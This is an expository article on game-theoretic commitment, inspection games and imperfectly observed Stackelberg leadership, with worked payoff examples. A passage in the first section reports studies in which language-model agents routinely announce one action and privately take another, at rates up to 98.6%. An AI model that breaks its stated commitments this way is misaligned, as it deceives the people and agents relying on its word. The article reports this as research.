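# Open commitment or private adaptation when agents can inspect each other's policies

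## What it means to commit to a policy, hide one, or inspect one

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, including any randomization and any learning from past play. An agent commits to a policy when it binds itself to follow the rule and others can verify this before they act. The textbook example is a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. A software agent's program is itself a policy, and others can sometimes read it or run a copy of it.

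Suppose two agents meet every day, and one of them can publish its policy. If it publishes the policy and binds itself to it, the other agent will study the policy and respond in its own interest. If it publishes nothing, it can use hidden adaptation, which means watching the other agent for habits and adjusting its play to exploit them without revealing the rule it uses to adjust. Which option earns more depends on the game, how much the other agent can see, and what happens if it discovers the hidden rule.

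### A game in which commitment pays

A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of actions. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small payoff matrix to show the effect of commitment. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

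When both players choose at once, the row player earns more from U than from D whatever the column player does (1 rather than 0 against L, and 3 rather than 2 against R). This means that U strictly dominates D. A best response is the action or policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other side. The column player's best response to U is L, so the players choose U and L, and each earns 1. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others.

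Now suppose the row player (the leader) commits first, and the column player (the follower) sees the commitment and best-responds. A leader who commits to U still gets L in reply and earns 1. A leader who commits to D gives up the better action but gets R in reply and earns 2.

The leader can do even better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions from which the actual move is drawn. Suppose it commits to playing U with probability p. The follower then expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so it prefers R as long as p is below one half, and the leader earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. At p = 0.49, the leader earns 2.49. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favor, the leader earns 2.5. This is the Stackelberg value of the game, which is the most a leader can earn per round by committing to a mixed strategy that the follower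 best-responds to. The commitment that achieves it, with ties broken in the leader's favor, is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The tie rule matters little, since the leader can earn almost 2.5 by keeping p slightly below one half. But if p rises above one half, the follower switches to L, and at p = 0.51 the leader earns only 0.51.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes the same game with the leader's payoffs raised by one. In that version, committing to the dominated action raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, out of a possible 3.5. This result contradicts the paper's remark that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain from commitment.

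Conitzer's matrix is a general-sum game, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In such games, a leader who commits to an optimal mix never earns less than in equilibrium play and sometimes earns more. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the best commitment earns exactly what equilibrium play earns. Committing to Rock in rock-paper-scissors is a mistake, but Conitzer points out that committing to play each move with probability one third loses nothing, unless the opponent is someone who always plays Scissors. Against that opponent, the even mix averages zero, while Rock wins every round. An agent that defaults to an equilibrium strategy unless it has good reason to exploit a model of the other agent would therefore forgo a win per round until it trusted its model.

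### Announcing is not committing

A row player gains nothing by merely saying that it will play D. Switching to U earns it one more unit whatever the column player does, so a column player who foresees the switch answers L. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because they are non-binding and don't directly change payoffs.

Language models often announce one action and take another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put nine models into six standard games, assigned each a public announcement, and let it choose its action privately. The models broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In the follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents planned privately, made their announcements and then acted, for ten rounds. In groups running a single model, the rate of broken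 announcements ranged from 0%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the group's lowest effort, to 98.6%, for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about visiting a bar that is fun only when uncrowded. A high rate does not always mean exploitation. When five Llama agents split a restaurant bill, they announced expensive orders, placed cheap ones nearly every time, and earned 2.99 each, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 2. In groups that combined models, some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

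A real commitment must bind the agent to its policy, and others must be able to check it. According to Garrido-Merchán, a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. His example of a credible commitment by a machine is a model with frozen weights, meaning learned parameters that are no longer updated. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* describes cryptographic commitment devices that algorithmic agents already use, with millions to billions of dollars at stake, and warns of security problems.

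### What an inspector can see

Inspection is access to another agent's policy before acting, and that access can be exact, noisy or partial. An inspector might see any of five different things.

| What the inspector sees | Example in rock-paper-scissors | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The realized move | Paper, this round | The odds in later rounds |
| The probabilities | One third each | The move drawn this round |
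| The learning rule | Favor whatever would have won most often so far | The draw, if the rule randomizes |
| The full source code | The rule and all its exceptions | The draw, if random numbers come from outside the program |
| Past behavior only | Paper in 34 of the last 100 rounds | The rule, and whether it is about to change |

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between the top two rows with a rock-paper-scissors robot that plays each move with probability one third. An inspector who learns only these probabilities gains no advantage, but one who can predict the robot's random number generator wins every round. If the owner instead picks at random among a Rock robot, a Paper robot and a Scissors robot, and sends that one out for inspection, an inspector who reads its probabilities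 also learns its move, because the random choice has already been made.

Timing also affects the leader's payoff in Conitzer's matrix. A leader who shows the follower an even mix earns 2.5. A leader who instead flips a fair coin first and openly commits to the result averages 1.5, because the follower replies to U with L and to D with R.

A player who randomizes can be hurt even if an opponent sees only part of the outcome. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) considers a zero-sum game in which a defender has two guards for four targets. If the attacker knows only the odds, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, for an average payoff of 0. Now suppose the attacker can also see whether target 1 is guarded that day. If the guards always cover either 1 and 2 together or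 3 and 4 together, the attacker can infer where both guards are, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. Using a more varied set of pairings, with the same odds for each target, raises it to −8/9. The defender does best against this leak by changing the odds and always guarding target 1, so that the attacker learns nothing by looking at it, which gives an average of −1/3.

An agent is sometimes better off if others can see its draw. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a lender, Alice, who can trust Bob's robot with her money or walk out. If the robot cooperates, each side gains 20 (in thousands of dollars); if it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100; if she walks out, both get nothing. For a fee of 2, she may analyze the robot first. When the analysis reveals the robot's actual move, the game has an equilibrium that leaves both better off than no deal. When it reveals only probabilities,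 Bob has reason to make the robot cooperate just often enough to keep Alice from walking out after she has paid for the analysis. That happens at five times in six, where her expected gain from trusting the robot is 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0, so she can't recover the fee. Alice foresees this and walks out at the start, so Bob loses the deal because he can keep the draw hidden. This result depends on Alice having only two choices. If she can also lend on safer, less profitable terms, Bob has to keep his robot cooperating about 88% of the time to win her full trust, and reading the probabilities can again help both of them.

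Source code is the most informative of the five because it contains the probabilities, the learning rule and any special treatment of particular opponents. When all players are programs that receive one another's code before acting, a Nash equilibrium among them is called a program equilibrium.

An observer of past behavior has the least to go on, and yet most real cases of commitment to a mix rest on exactly this. The usual argument for security patrols is that attackers can watch for a long time before they act, so the defender acquires a reputation for certain odds. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, doubt that attackers can always reconstruct the odds this way. There is a further difficulty when some actions look alike from outside. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives this game, again with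 the would-be leader choosing the row:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

With no commitment, the leader plays its dominant action a, the follower answers B, and the leader earns 2. With full commitment, the leader mixes a and b evenly, the follower answers A, and the leader earns 6.5. Suppose outsiders cannot tell a from b, or c from d. Nobody will believe that the leader plays b, because it could switch to a unnoticed and earn more. It can still build a reputation for playing a or b half the time and c or d the other half. The best outcome it can support is an even mix of a and d, which the follower answers with an even mix of A and B, and the leader earns 3.5. An agent can therefore build a reputation only for behavior that observers can tell apart, and within each group of indistinguishable actions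 it has to play whichever is best for it.

### Committed is not the same as fixed

Whether an agent is committed is often confused with whether its policy is fixed. An agent is committed if it can no longer replace its policy with another, and free if it still can. A policy is fixed if it prescribes the same odds every round, and adaptive if the odds respond to what has happened. A player who always throws Scissors out of habit has a fixed policy but is free to change it. A player who publishes a binding promise to play Rock, Paper and Scissors one third of the time each is committed to a fixed policy. A player who adapts in secret is free and has an adaptive policy.

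A published learning rule is both committed and adaptive, because its owner cannot replace it but the play it produces may change every round. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) study a learner that commits to an algorithm for turning the history of play into its next mixed strategy. The other side observes the algorithm and plans its best response over the whole game. The paper's examples include market designers and large corporations that must publish their algorithms up front. Many such algorithms are no-regret learners, meaning that their average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

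*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert and Dawkins, 2025) shows that a leader can gain by learning about a follower and adapting, even when the follower is fully strategic, and that the power to commit does not account for all of the gain. A folk theorem from dynamic pricing had suggested that such learning would not help, since a follower who knows that it is being studied would disguise its preferences.

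Freezing a model's weights fixes its policy, but the model can still read the record of earlier rounds and act on it. In the restaurant game of Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the next, with no retraining in between.

### Three payoffs to compare

To decide whether to publish its policy, an agent needs to compare three payoffs per round: O from open commitment, H from private play while the policy stays hidden, and F from private play once the other side has discovered the policy and responds. Korzhyk and colleagues write the payoff of a leader who is unsure of being observed as a weighted sum of the observed and unobserved cases, and the same method works for a hidden policy. If the other side knows the policy in a share q of all rounds, private play earns an average of (1 − q)H + qF. When H is larger than O and O is larger than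 F, private play earns more than open commitment as long as q is below (H − O)/(H − F).

In Conitzer's first matrix, a column player who trusts that the row player will choose D plays R. The row player can then privately choose U and earn 3, but once found out it faces L and earns 1. Open commitment to the even mix earns 2.5, so the threshold is 0.5/2, or one quarter. Over a hundred rounds, private play does better only if the secret lasts for more than 75 of them. The figure of 3 assumes a trusting opponent. A column player who works out the row player's incentives will play L from the first round, so private play earns 1 throughout. Any estimate of H therefore has to include an assumption about what the other player believes when it cannot see the policy.

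In rock-paper-scissors against the habitual Scissors player, open commitment earns 0, private Rock earns 1, and Rock met by Paper loses 1, so private Rock breaks even if it stays secret half the time. An agent that is free to change can limit its losses by returning to the even mix when it notices the opponent moving to Paper. This works if the opponent has discovered only the agent's current habit, but an opponent who has discovered how the agent adjusts can predict the switch and plan around it.

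## An inspector who announces how often he will inspect

An inspection game models an inspector with limited resources and another party that would profit from breaking the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and environmental pollution among its applications. The inspector can't check everyone every day, so he inspects at random. He can keep his inspection rate secret or publicly commit to it.

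An example from Turocy and von Stengel's introductory survey of game theory shows the payoff from each choice. Here the inspected party is a firm that can comply or cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

The inspector loses 1 when he inspects a firm that complies. When the firm cheats, he loses 10 if he misses it and 6 if he catches it. The firm gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 90 if caught.

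### Play without an announcement

No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If the firm always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting. If he doesn't inspect, the firm cheats, which makes inspecting worthwhile, and if he inspects, the firm prefers to comply. Both sides therefore have to randomize, and each will do so only if its two actions give it the same expected payoff.

Suppose the inspector inspects with probability p. The firm gets 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p from cheating and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent at p = 1/10. Now suppose the firm cheats with probability q. The inspector gets −10q from staying home and −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q from inspecting, so he is indifferent at q = 1/5. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore inspects one time in ten and gets −2, while the firm cheats one time in five and gets 0.

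Each side's odds depend only on the other side's payoffs, so a larger fine would not reduce cheating. If the firm's loss when caught rose from 90 to 190, the inspector would inspect half as often, but the firm would still cheat one time in five and the inspector would still get −2.

### The same inspection rate, announced

Suppose the inspector commits to inspecting with probability 1/10, and the firm can verify the rate but not whether he will come today. The firm's expected payoff is then 0 whether it cheats or complies. If it complies, the inspector loses only the 1 that each inspection takes from his payoff, so he expects −1 × 1/10 = −1/10.

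He inspects as often as before, so his whole gain comes from the change in the firm's behavior. At this rate he gets −0.1 when the firm complies and −0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = −9.6 when it cheats. The equilibrium payoff of −2 is the average of these, with weights of four fifths and one fifth. Without commitment, the firm must sometimes cheat in equilibrium, because the inspector would stop inspecting if it always complied. A binding announcement prevents him from stopping, so the firm still has a reason to comply even when it always does. Heavier fines now help as well. If the firm lost 190 when caught, he could announce a rate of 1/20 and get −1/20.

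If the inspector announces a rate of exactly 1/10, the firm is indifferent between complying and cheating, and if it cheats, he gets −9.6. He can avoid this by announcing a slightly higher rate. At 0.11, cheating earns the firm −1, so it strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector gets −0.11. Any rate above 1/10 works, so he can get as close to −1/10 as he likes. Theorists assume that the firm complies at exactly 1/10 because otherwise the inspector would want the smallest rate above 1/10, and no such number exists.

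The inspector must decide how far above 1/10 to set his rate. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this question comes up whenever the best commitment is a mix. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single best commitment. It is either a pure action, meaning one played with certainty, to which the follower has only one best response, or a mix at which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. In the inspection game, that other response lowers the inspector's payoff by 9.5. At a rate of 0.101, a firm that cheats out of carelessness, or because it has misread the rate, loses only 0.1 in expectation, while the inspector loses about 9.5. At 0.15, the firm loses 5 by the same mistake, and the extra inspections lower the inspector's payoff by only 0.05 compared with a rate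 of 1/10. The paper recommends methods that assume the follower may choose any response within a set margin of its best, including the one worst for the leader. In this game, that protection lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.01 for each extra percentage point of inspection.

### Inspecting less in secret

An inspector is tempted to stop inspecting if the firm trusts his announcement. If the firm complies because it believes he inspects at a rate of 1/10, he can stay home every day and get 0 instead of −1/10. If the firm finds out and he keeps staying home, it cheats every day and he gets −10. By the previous section's comparison of open and private payoffs, secretly staying home is better for him only if the firm knows about it in fewer than 0.1/10, or 1%, of rounds. If discovery instead returns both sides to the equilibrium, where he gets −2, the limit is 5%.

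The firm may soon notice. If the inspector really visited at a rate of 1/10, a 30-day stretch would pass without a visit only about 4% of the time. A firm that knows his costs but can't verify his rate has no reason to trust him, so he gets −2 from the start.

The announcement also loses its value if it reveals too much. If the firm learned each morning whether an inspection was coming, it would comply on one day in ten and cheat on the other nine, giving the inspector a payoff of −9.1. His best option would then be to inspect every day, for a payoff of −1.

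Over a longer period the firm can also count visits. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than days. The simplest version is a zero-sum game in which he has one inspection and the firm plans a single violation, losing as much if caught as it gains if not. If he still has the inspection with n days left, he uses it that day with probability 1/(n + 1), except on the last day, when he always uses it. Over ten days this gives a 1/11 chance of a visit on each of the first nine days and 2/11 on the last.

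Von Stengel then turns to games in which a violation is bad for the inspector even when he catches it. An inspector who can commit chooses the same schedule as in equilibrium, and the firm obeys the rules while inspections remain. Commitment raises the inspector's payoff but does not produce full compliance, because the firm can violate safely after the last visit.

### Why a leader does at least as well as in equilibrium

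The inspection game is an instance of a general theorem. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show that in a generic two-player game, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as the same player would in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at once. A game is generic if its payoffs have no exact coincidences that a tiny change would destroy. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately shows each player its own action, and neither player can gain by choosing a different one.

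The leader can always announce the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is then still a best response. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives the leader that payoff or more. If the follower picks such an action, the leader loses nothing by committing.

But the follower is indifferent among its best responses, so it might not pick the one the leader wants. In a generic game, the leader can prevent this by shifting its mix slightly so that the action it wants becomes the follower's only best response. In the inspection game, raising the probability of inspection from 0.10 to 0.11 did this.

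The same argument shows that commitment strictly helps if the leader, at its equilibrium mix, cares which best response the follower chooses. Suppose an insurer paid the inspector 9.5 whenever the firm cheated, caught or not. His payoffs against a cheating firm would become −0.5 and 3.5. The equilibrium probabilities would stay at 1/10 for inspecting and 1/5 for cheating, because the payment does not affect whether an inspection is worthwhile. But at an inspection rate of 1/10 he would get −0.1 whether the firm complied or cheated, so announcing the rate would gain him nothing. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) gives a similar pair of games, with the same equilibrium but very different gains from commitment.

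### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires that the leader can commit to a mix. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A leader who commits to a single action loses every time, as with Rock in rock-paper-scissors, but a leader who commits to an even mix gets the equilibrium payoff of 0.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so announcing even the best mix brings no gain. In such a game, the follower's best response is always the worst one for the leader, so the leader can only choose the mix with the highest guaranteed payoff. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, equilibrium play earns the same amount. Leonardos and Melolidakis extend the result to some games that are not zero-sum. There is still no gain if a change of strategy that benefits the player making it never helps the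 other player, and a change that leaves one player's payoff the same also leaves the other's the same.

They also show that in generic games, a pure action that is the best possible commitment always forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. This is because a small shift toward any other action would leave that response unchanged, so if another action were better for the leader, the leader would shift toward it. A leader whose best commitment beats every Nash equilibrium must therefore randomize. Given the result of Bulinski and colleagues, such a leader's best mix will almost always be at a tie, so the leader has to choose a margin as the inspector does.

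In games that are not generic, a shift may fail to break the tie. Suppose the follower earns 1 whatever happens, and the leader's better action yields −1 or 2 depending on what the follower does. No announcement can give the follower a reason to prefer one response, so the leader can get anything from −1 to 2, both in Nash equilibrium and under commitment. A leader who gives up an equilibrium worth 2 to commit might end up with −1. Von Stengel and Zamir can compare only the two sets of payoffs here, and the lowest and highest commitment payoffs are no lower than the lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively.

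Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One reason is that an announcement can help a team of followers coordinate. For example, a leader might hide in one of two rooms from two searchers who catch him only if both enter his room. The searchers win what the leader loses, and they have no secret signal to help them coordinate. In one equilibrium, all three pick a room by flipping separate coins, and the searchers catch him a quarter of the time. They would do better to enter the same room, but if they settled on the left one, he would hide in the right one. Once he commits to his coin flip, they can both safely go left, and they catch him half the time. If the searchers always coordinate on their best joint response, he cannot do better by announcing different odds.

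### What happens to the follower

The theorem does not guarantee that the follower benefits from the leader's commitment. In the inspection game, the firm earns 0 with or without the announcement. In Conitzer's matrix from the previous section, the leader's commitment to an even mix lowers the follower's payoff from 1 to 0.5.

Leonardos and Melolidakis work out when the follower can earn less under commitment than in every Nash equilibrium, for generic games in which each player has two actions. The leader must have a strictly dominated action and commit to playing it some of the time. The inspector has no such action, but Conitzer's leader has one, D. The follower's equilibrium payoff must also be higher than the amount it could secure for itself whatever the leader did, because a follower that best-responds to the leader's announcement never earns less than that amount.

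Commitment can also help both sides. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both earn that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Each player wants to name one less than the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. A leader who can commit does best by naming 97, 99 or 100 with probability one third each. The follower can then do no better than to name 99, and each player averages 98⅓. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that these choices are much closer to what people do in experiments than the equilibrium is.

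Where only the leader gains, both players may want to lead. If the firm could bind itself to cheat slightly less than one time in five, the inspector's best response would be not to inspect, and the firm would earn almost 2 instead of 0. Leonardos and Melolidakis regard the question of who gets to lead as unsettled. For inspections, the inspector is a natural candidate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats him as the leader, who announces his strategy and commits to it.

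### Computing the best announcement

When each player has two actions, simple algebra is enough to find the best commitment. For larger games, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method in 2006 that uses linear programs. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve it quickly. For each follower action, the method calculates the most the leader could earn with a commitment that makes that action a best response.

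Write u₁ for the leader's payoff and u₂ for the follower's. For a given follower action t, the program chooses a probability p(s) for every leader action s so as to

- maximize Σ p(s) · u₁(s, t)
- subject to Σ p(s) · [u₂(s, t) − u₂(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every other follower action t′
- with Σ p(s) = 1 and every p(s) ≥ 0.

The sums run over the leader's actions. The first line is the leader's expected payoff when the follower plays t, and the second ensures that the follower has no better action than t. The leader solves the program once for each follower action and announces the mix from the program that gives the highest payoff. Some programs may have no solution, because no mix makes t a best response.

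The inspection game needs two programs. With p again the probability of an inspection, they reduce to the following.

| Follower action | Inspector maximizes | Constraint | Best p | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −p | 100p − 10 ≥ 0 | 1/10 | −0.1 |
| Cheat | −10 + 4p | 10 − 100p ≥ 0 | 1/10 | −9.6 |

The inspector takes the first row. Both programs give the same rate, 1/10, because it is the lowest rate at which the firm is willing to comply and the highest at which it is willing to cheat. The method assumes that the firm breaks the tie in his favor, so he has to add his margin afterwards.

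Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk later merged the separate programs into one, which gives a short proof of the comparison with correlated equilibria. The leader draws a pair of actions, tells the follower which one to play, and plays the other itself. The constraints ensure that the follower wants to obey. A correlated equilibrium must satisfy these constraints and a second set that ensures the leader wants to obey too. Adding constraints can't raise a maximum, so the best correlated equilibrium can't give the leader a higher payoff than the best commitment. With two players, the leader can always do as well by giving the same advice every time, which amounts to announcing an ordinary mix. With three or more players, varying the advice may give the leader a higher payoff.

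The number of programs equals the number of follower actions, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. Testing announcements one by one quickly becomes impractical, because a leader with ten actions would have more than four trillion mixes to check even if she considered only whole percentages. Finding a Nash equilibrium also appears to be harder than finding the best commitment. Finding an equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, and Conitzer writes that computer scientists generally stop looking for an efficient algorithm once they have such a result.

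## A market leader whose choice is seen imperfectly

The firm in the inspection game could verify the inspector's rate, but a firm in a market may have only a rough idea of what its rival has done. The classic case is a duopoly, a market with two sellers. In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg described the advantage of moving first in such a market.

*Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) describes a market where the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each produces 8 and earns 64, which is the Cournot outcome. If one firm can commit to producing 12 before the other decides, the other's best response is to produce 6. The leader then earns 72 and the follower 36, which is the Stackelberg outcome.

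Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether the leader keeps its advantage when the follower sees the leader's choice with a little noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which each firm chooses between two outputs. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
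| **Medium** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns one more from Medium than from Large whatever the follower does, so when the firms choose simultaneously, both produce Medium and earn 4. If the follower sees the leader's output perfectly, the leader produces Large, the follower responds with Small, and the leader earns 5.

### How a 1% error undoes the commitment

Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is correct 99% of the time. The leader still can't change its output once it has chosen.

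If the follower is certain that the leader produces Large, it treats a report of Medium as an error and still produces Small, expecting to earn 2 instead of 1. But if the follower produces Small regardless of the report, the leader has a reason to switch to Medium and earn 6. The Stackelberg outcome is therefore no longer an equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies.

The follower could try to get the leader to choose Large by always believing the report. The leader would then expect to earn 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 = 4.98 from Large and only 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 4.02 from Medium, so it would choose Large. But a follower that knows this does better by ignoring the rare report of Medium, and the leader is again tempted to switch to Medium.

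When both firms produce Medium, neither gains by changing its output. The follower expects Medium and dismisses any report of Large as an error, so the leader gains nothing by producing Large. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, even if the report is wrong only one time in a million. Bagwell concluded that the slightest noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

### An equilibrium close to leadership

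van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. The noisy game also has an equilibrium in which the leader almost always produces Large.

For the follower to take a report of Medium seriously, the leader must sometimes produce Medium. Suppose it produces Medium 1% of the time and Large otherwise. A report of Medium is then equally likely to be correct (0.01 × 0.99) or to be a misreport of Large (0.99 × 0.01). In either case the follower gains 1 by responding correctly to the leader's true choice, so it is indifferent and willing to randomize. After a report of Large, the follower is almost certain that the report is true and produces Small.

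The leader must be indifferent too. Let r be the probability that the follower produces Small after a report of Medium. The leader earns 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01r) from Large and 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99r) from Medium. These are equal when r is about 0.49, and the leader then earns 4.99, only 0.01 less than it would without noise.

If the report is wrong with probability e, the leader's payoff in this equilibrium is 5 − e/(1 − 2e), or about 4.88 when reports are 90% accurate. Turocy shows that the equilibrium holds as long as reports are at least 75% accurate, and at 75% the leader earns 4.5. Below that, Large would not be worthwhile for the leader even if the follower believed every report. At 70% accuracy, for example, the leader would earn 4.4 from Large and 4.6 from Medium.

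In a third equilibrium, the leader produces Large only 1% of the time and earns 4.01. With 99% accuracy, the leader can therefore earn 4, 4.01 or 4.99 in equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory for choosing among equilibria, which selects the one where the leader earns 4.99. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that a generic game with any number of players has at least one outcome under perfect observation that equilibria approximate when observation is slightly noisy.

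### Which equilibrium players reach

Players who learn by trial and error may not reach the outcome that theory predicts for perfectly rational players. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied large groups of leaders and followers who gradually adopt whatever earns more. The payoffs differ slightly from Bagwell's but have the same structure.

The first case is the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Groups that start near the Cournot outcome move toward it, and the range of starting points that lead there doesn't shrink to nothing as the noise disappears. Near the mixed equilibrium, play cycles. When nearly all leaders produce Large, followers stop acting on the reports. Leaders then switch to Medium, followers start acting on them again, and leaders return to Large.

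In finite groups whose members occasionally experiment at random, the Cournot outcome prevails in the long run if each group has more than 1/e members, where e is the error rate of the reports. If reports are 99% accurate, that means more than 100 members. Only one of the processes studied favors leadership as the noise vanishes. In that process, players always switch to a best response to the current mix of strategies in the other group, which requires them to know that mix exactly, an assumption Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

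Laboratory evidence suggests the opposite. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a similar two-by-two game for money. The leader earned 4.80 German marks in the Stackelberg outcome and 3.20 in the Cournot outcome. Leaders wrote their choices on stickers inside sealed envelopes, and a chip drawn from an urn of 100 chips determined whether the report on the outside of the envelope was true. Nobody met the same opponent twice. Followers opened the envelope after deciding, so everyone could learn how reliable the reports were.

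| Report accuracy | Rounds | Leaders choosing Large, first round | Leaders choosing Large, last round | Stackelberg outcomes, all rounds | Cournot outcomes, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round when reports were 90% accurate, but it failed as players gained experience. Followers mostly treated the report as fact. After a report of Large, they chose Medium in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% when they saw Large directly. Leaders learned that followers believed the reports and increasingly chose Large. The group with perfect reports did not converge in the same way, apparently because the game was so simple that some players got bored and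 tried something else.

The followers lost little by trusting the reports. In Bagwell's matrix, when the leader always produces Large, a follower that believes every report earns only 0.01 less per round than one that ignores the reports. Players therefore have little reason to stop trusting the reports within ten rounds, so the experiment can't rule out the slow drift that Oechssler and Schlag describe.

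Leadership is also weaker when players have more options. Hildenbrand reports that the Stackelberg prediction is nearly perfect in noisy experiments where each player has two actions, but that an experiment with twenty actions per player gave results much like those of ordinary Stackelberg markets, where the predicted outcome is rare. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran duopoly experiments in which followers saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. Leaders had a larger advantage when followers were more likely to see their output, but they didn't exploit it fully. Followers who saw a leader trying to exploit its position produced more than their best response, which made leaders more cautious.

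### When the follower has to pay to look

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) replaces noise with a small fee that followers can pay to see the leader's action perfectly. A follower that is certain of the leader's choice won't pay to see it, and a leader that knows this will switch to a different action. Again, no pure-strategy equilibrium preserves the value of commitment, but a mixed-strategy equilibrium can.

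In Bagwell's matrix, when the follower must pay a fee of 0.01 to see the leader's choice, the leader produces Medium 1% of the time and Large otherwise. Looking lets the follower answer Medium with Medium, which earns it one more unit in 1% of rounds, exactly enough to cover the fee. The follower looks half the time and otherwise produces Small. Medium therefore earns the leader 4 when the follower looks and 6 when it doesn't, an average of 5. Large also earns 5, so the leader keeps its full Stackelberg payoff.

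This solution fails in many games where the leader can choose any output. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain why with contests in which two sides spend effort to win a prize. The leader has a single best level of effort however often the follower looks, so it never randomizes. The follower can work out that level without looking, so it never pays the fee to look, and the leader earns only what it would if both sides moved at once. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends this result to standard Stackelberg markets. In Hildenbrand's market, even a tiny fee would reduce the leader's profit from 72 to 64.

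Morgan and Várdy find that commitment keeps its value in tournaments if the follower's fee for seeing the leader's result is small enough. That result depends partly on luck, so the follower can't predict it from the leader's effort alone. A long jumper, for example, may know exactly how hard a rival will try and still want to know how far the rival jumped.

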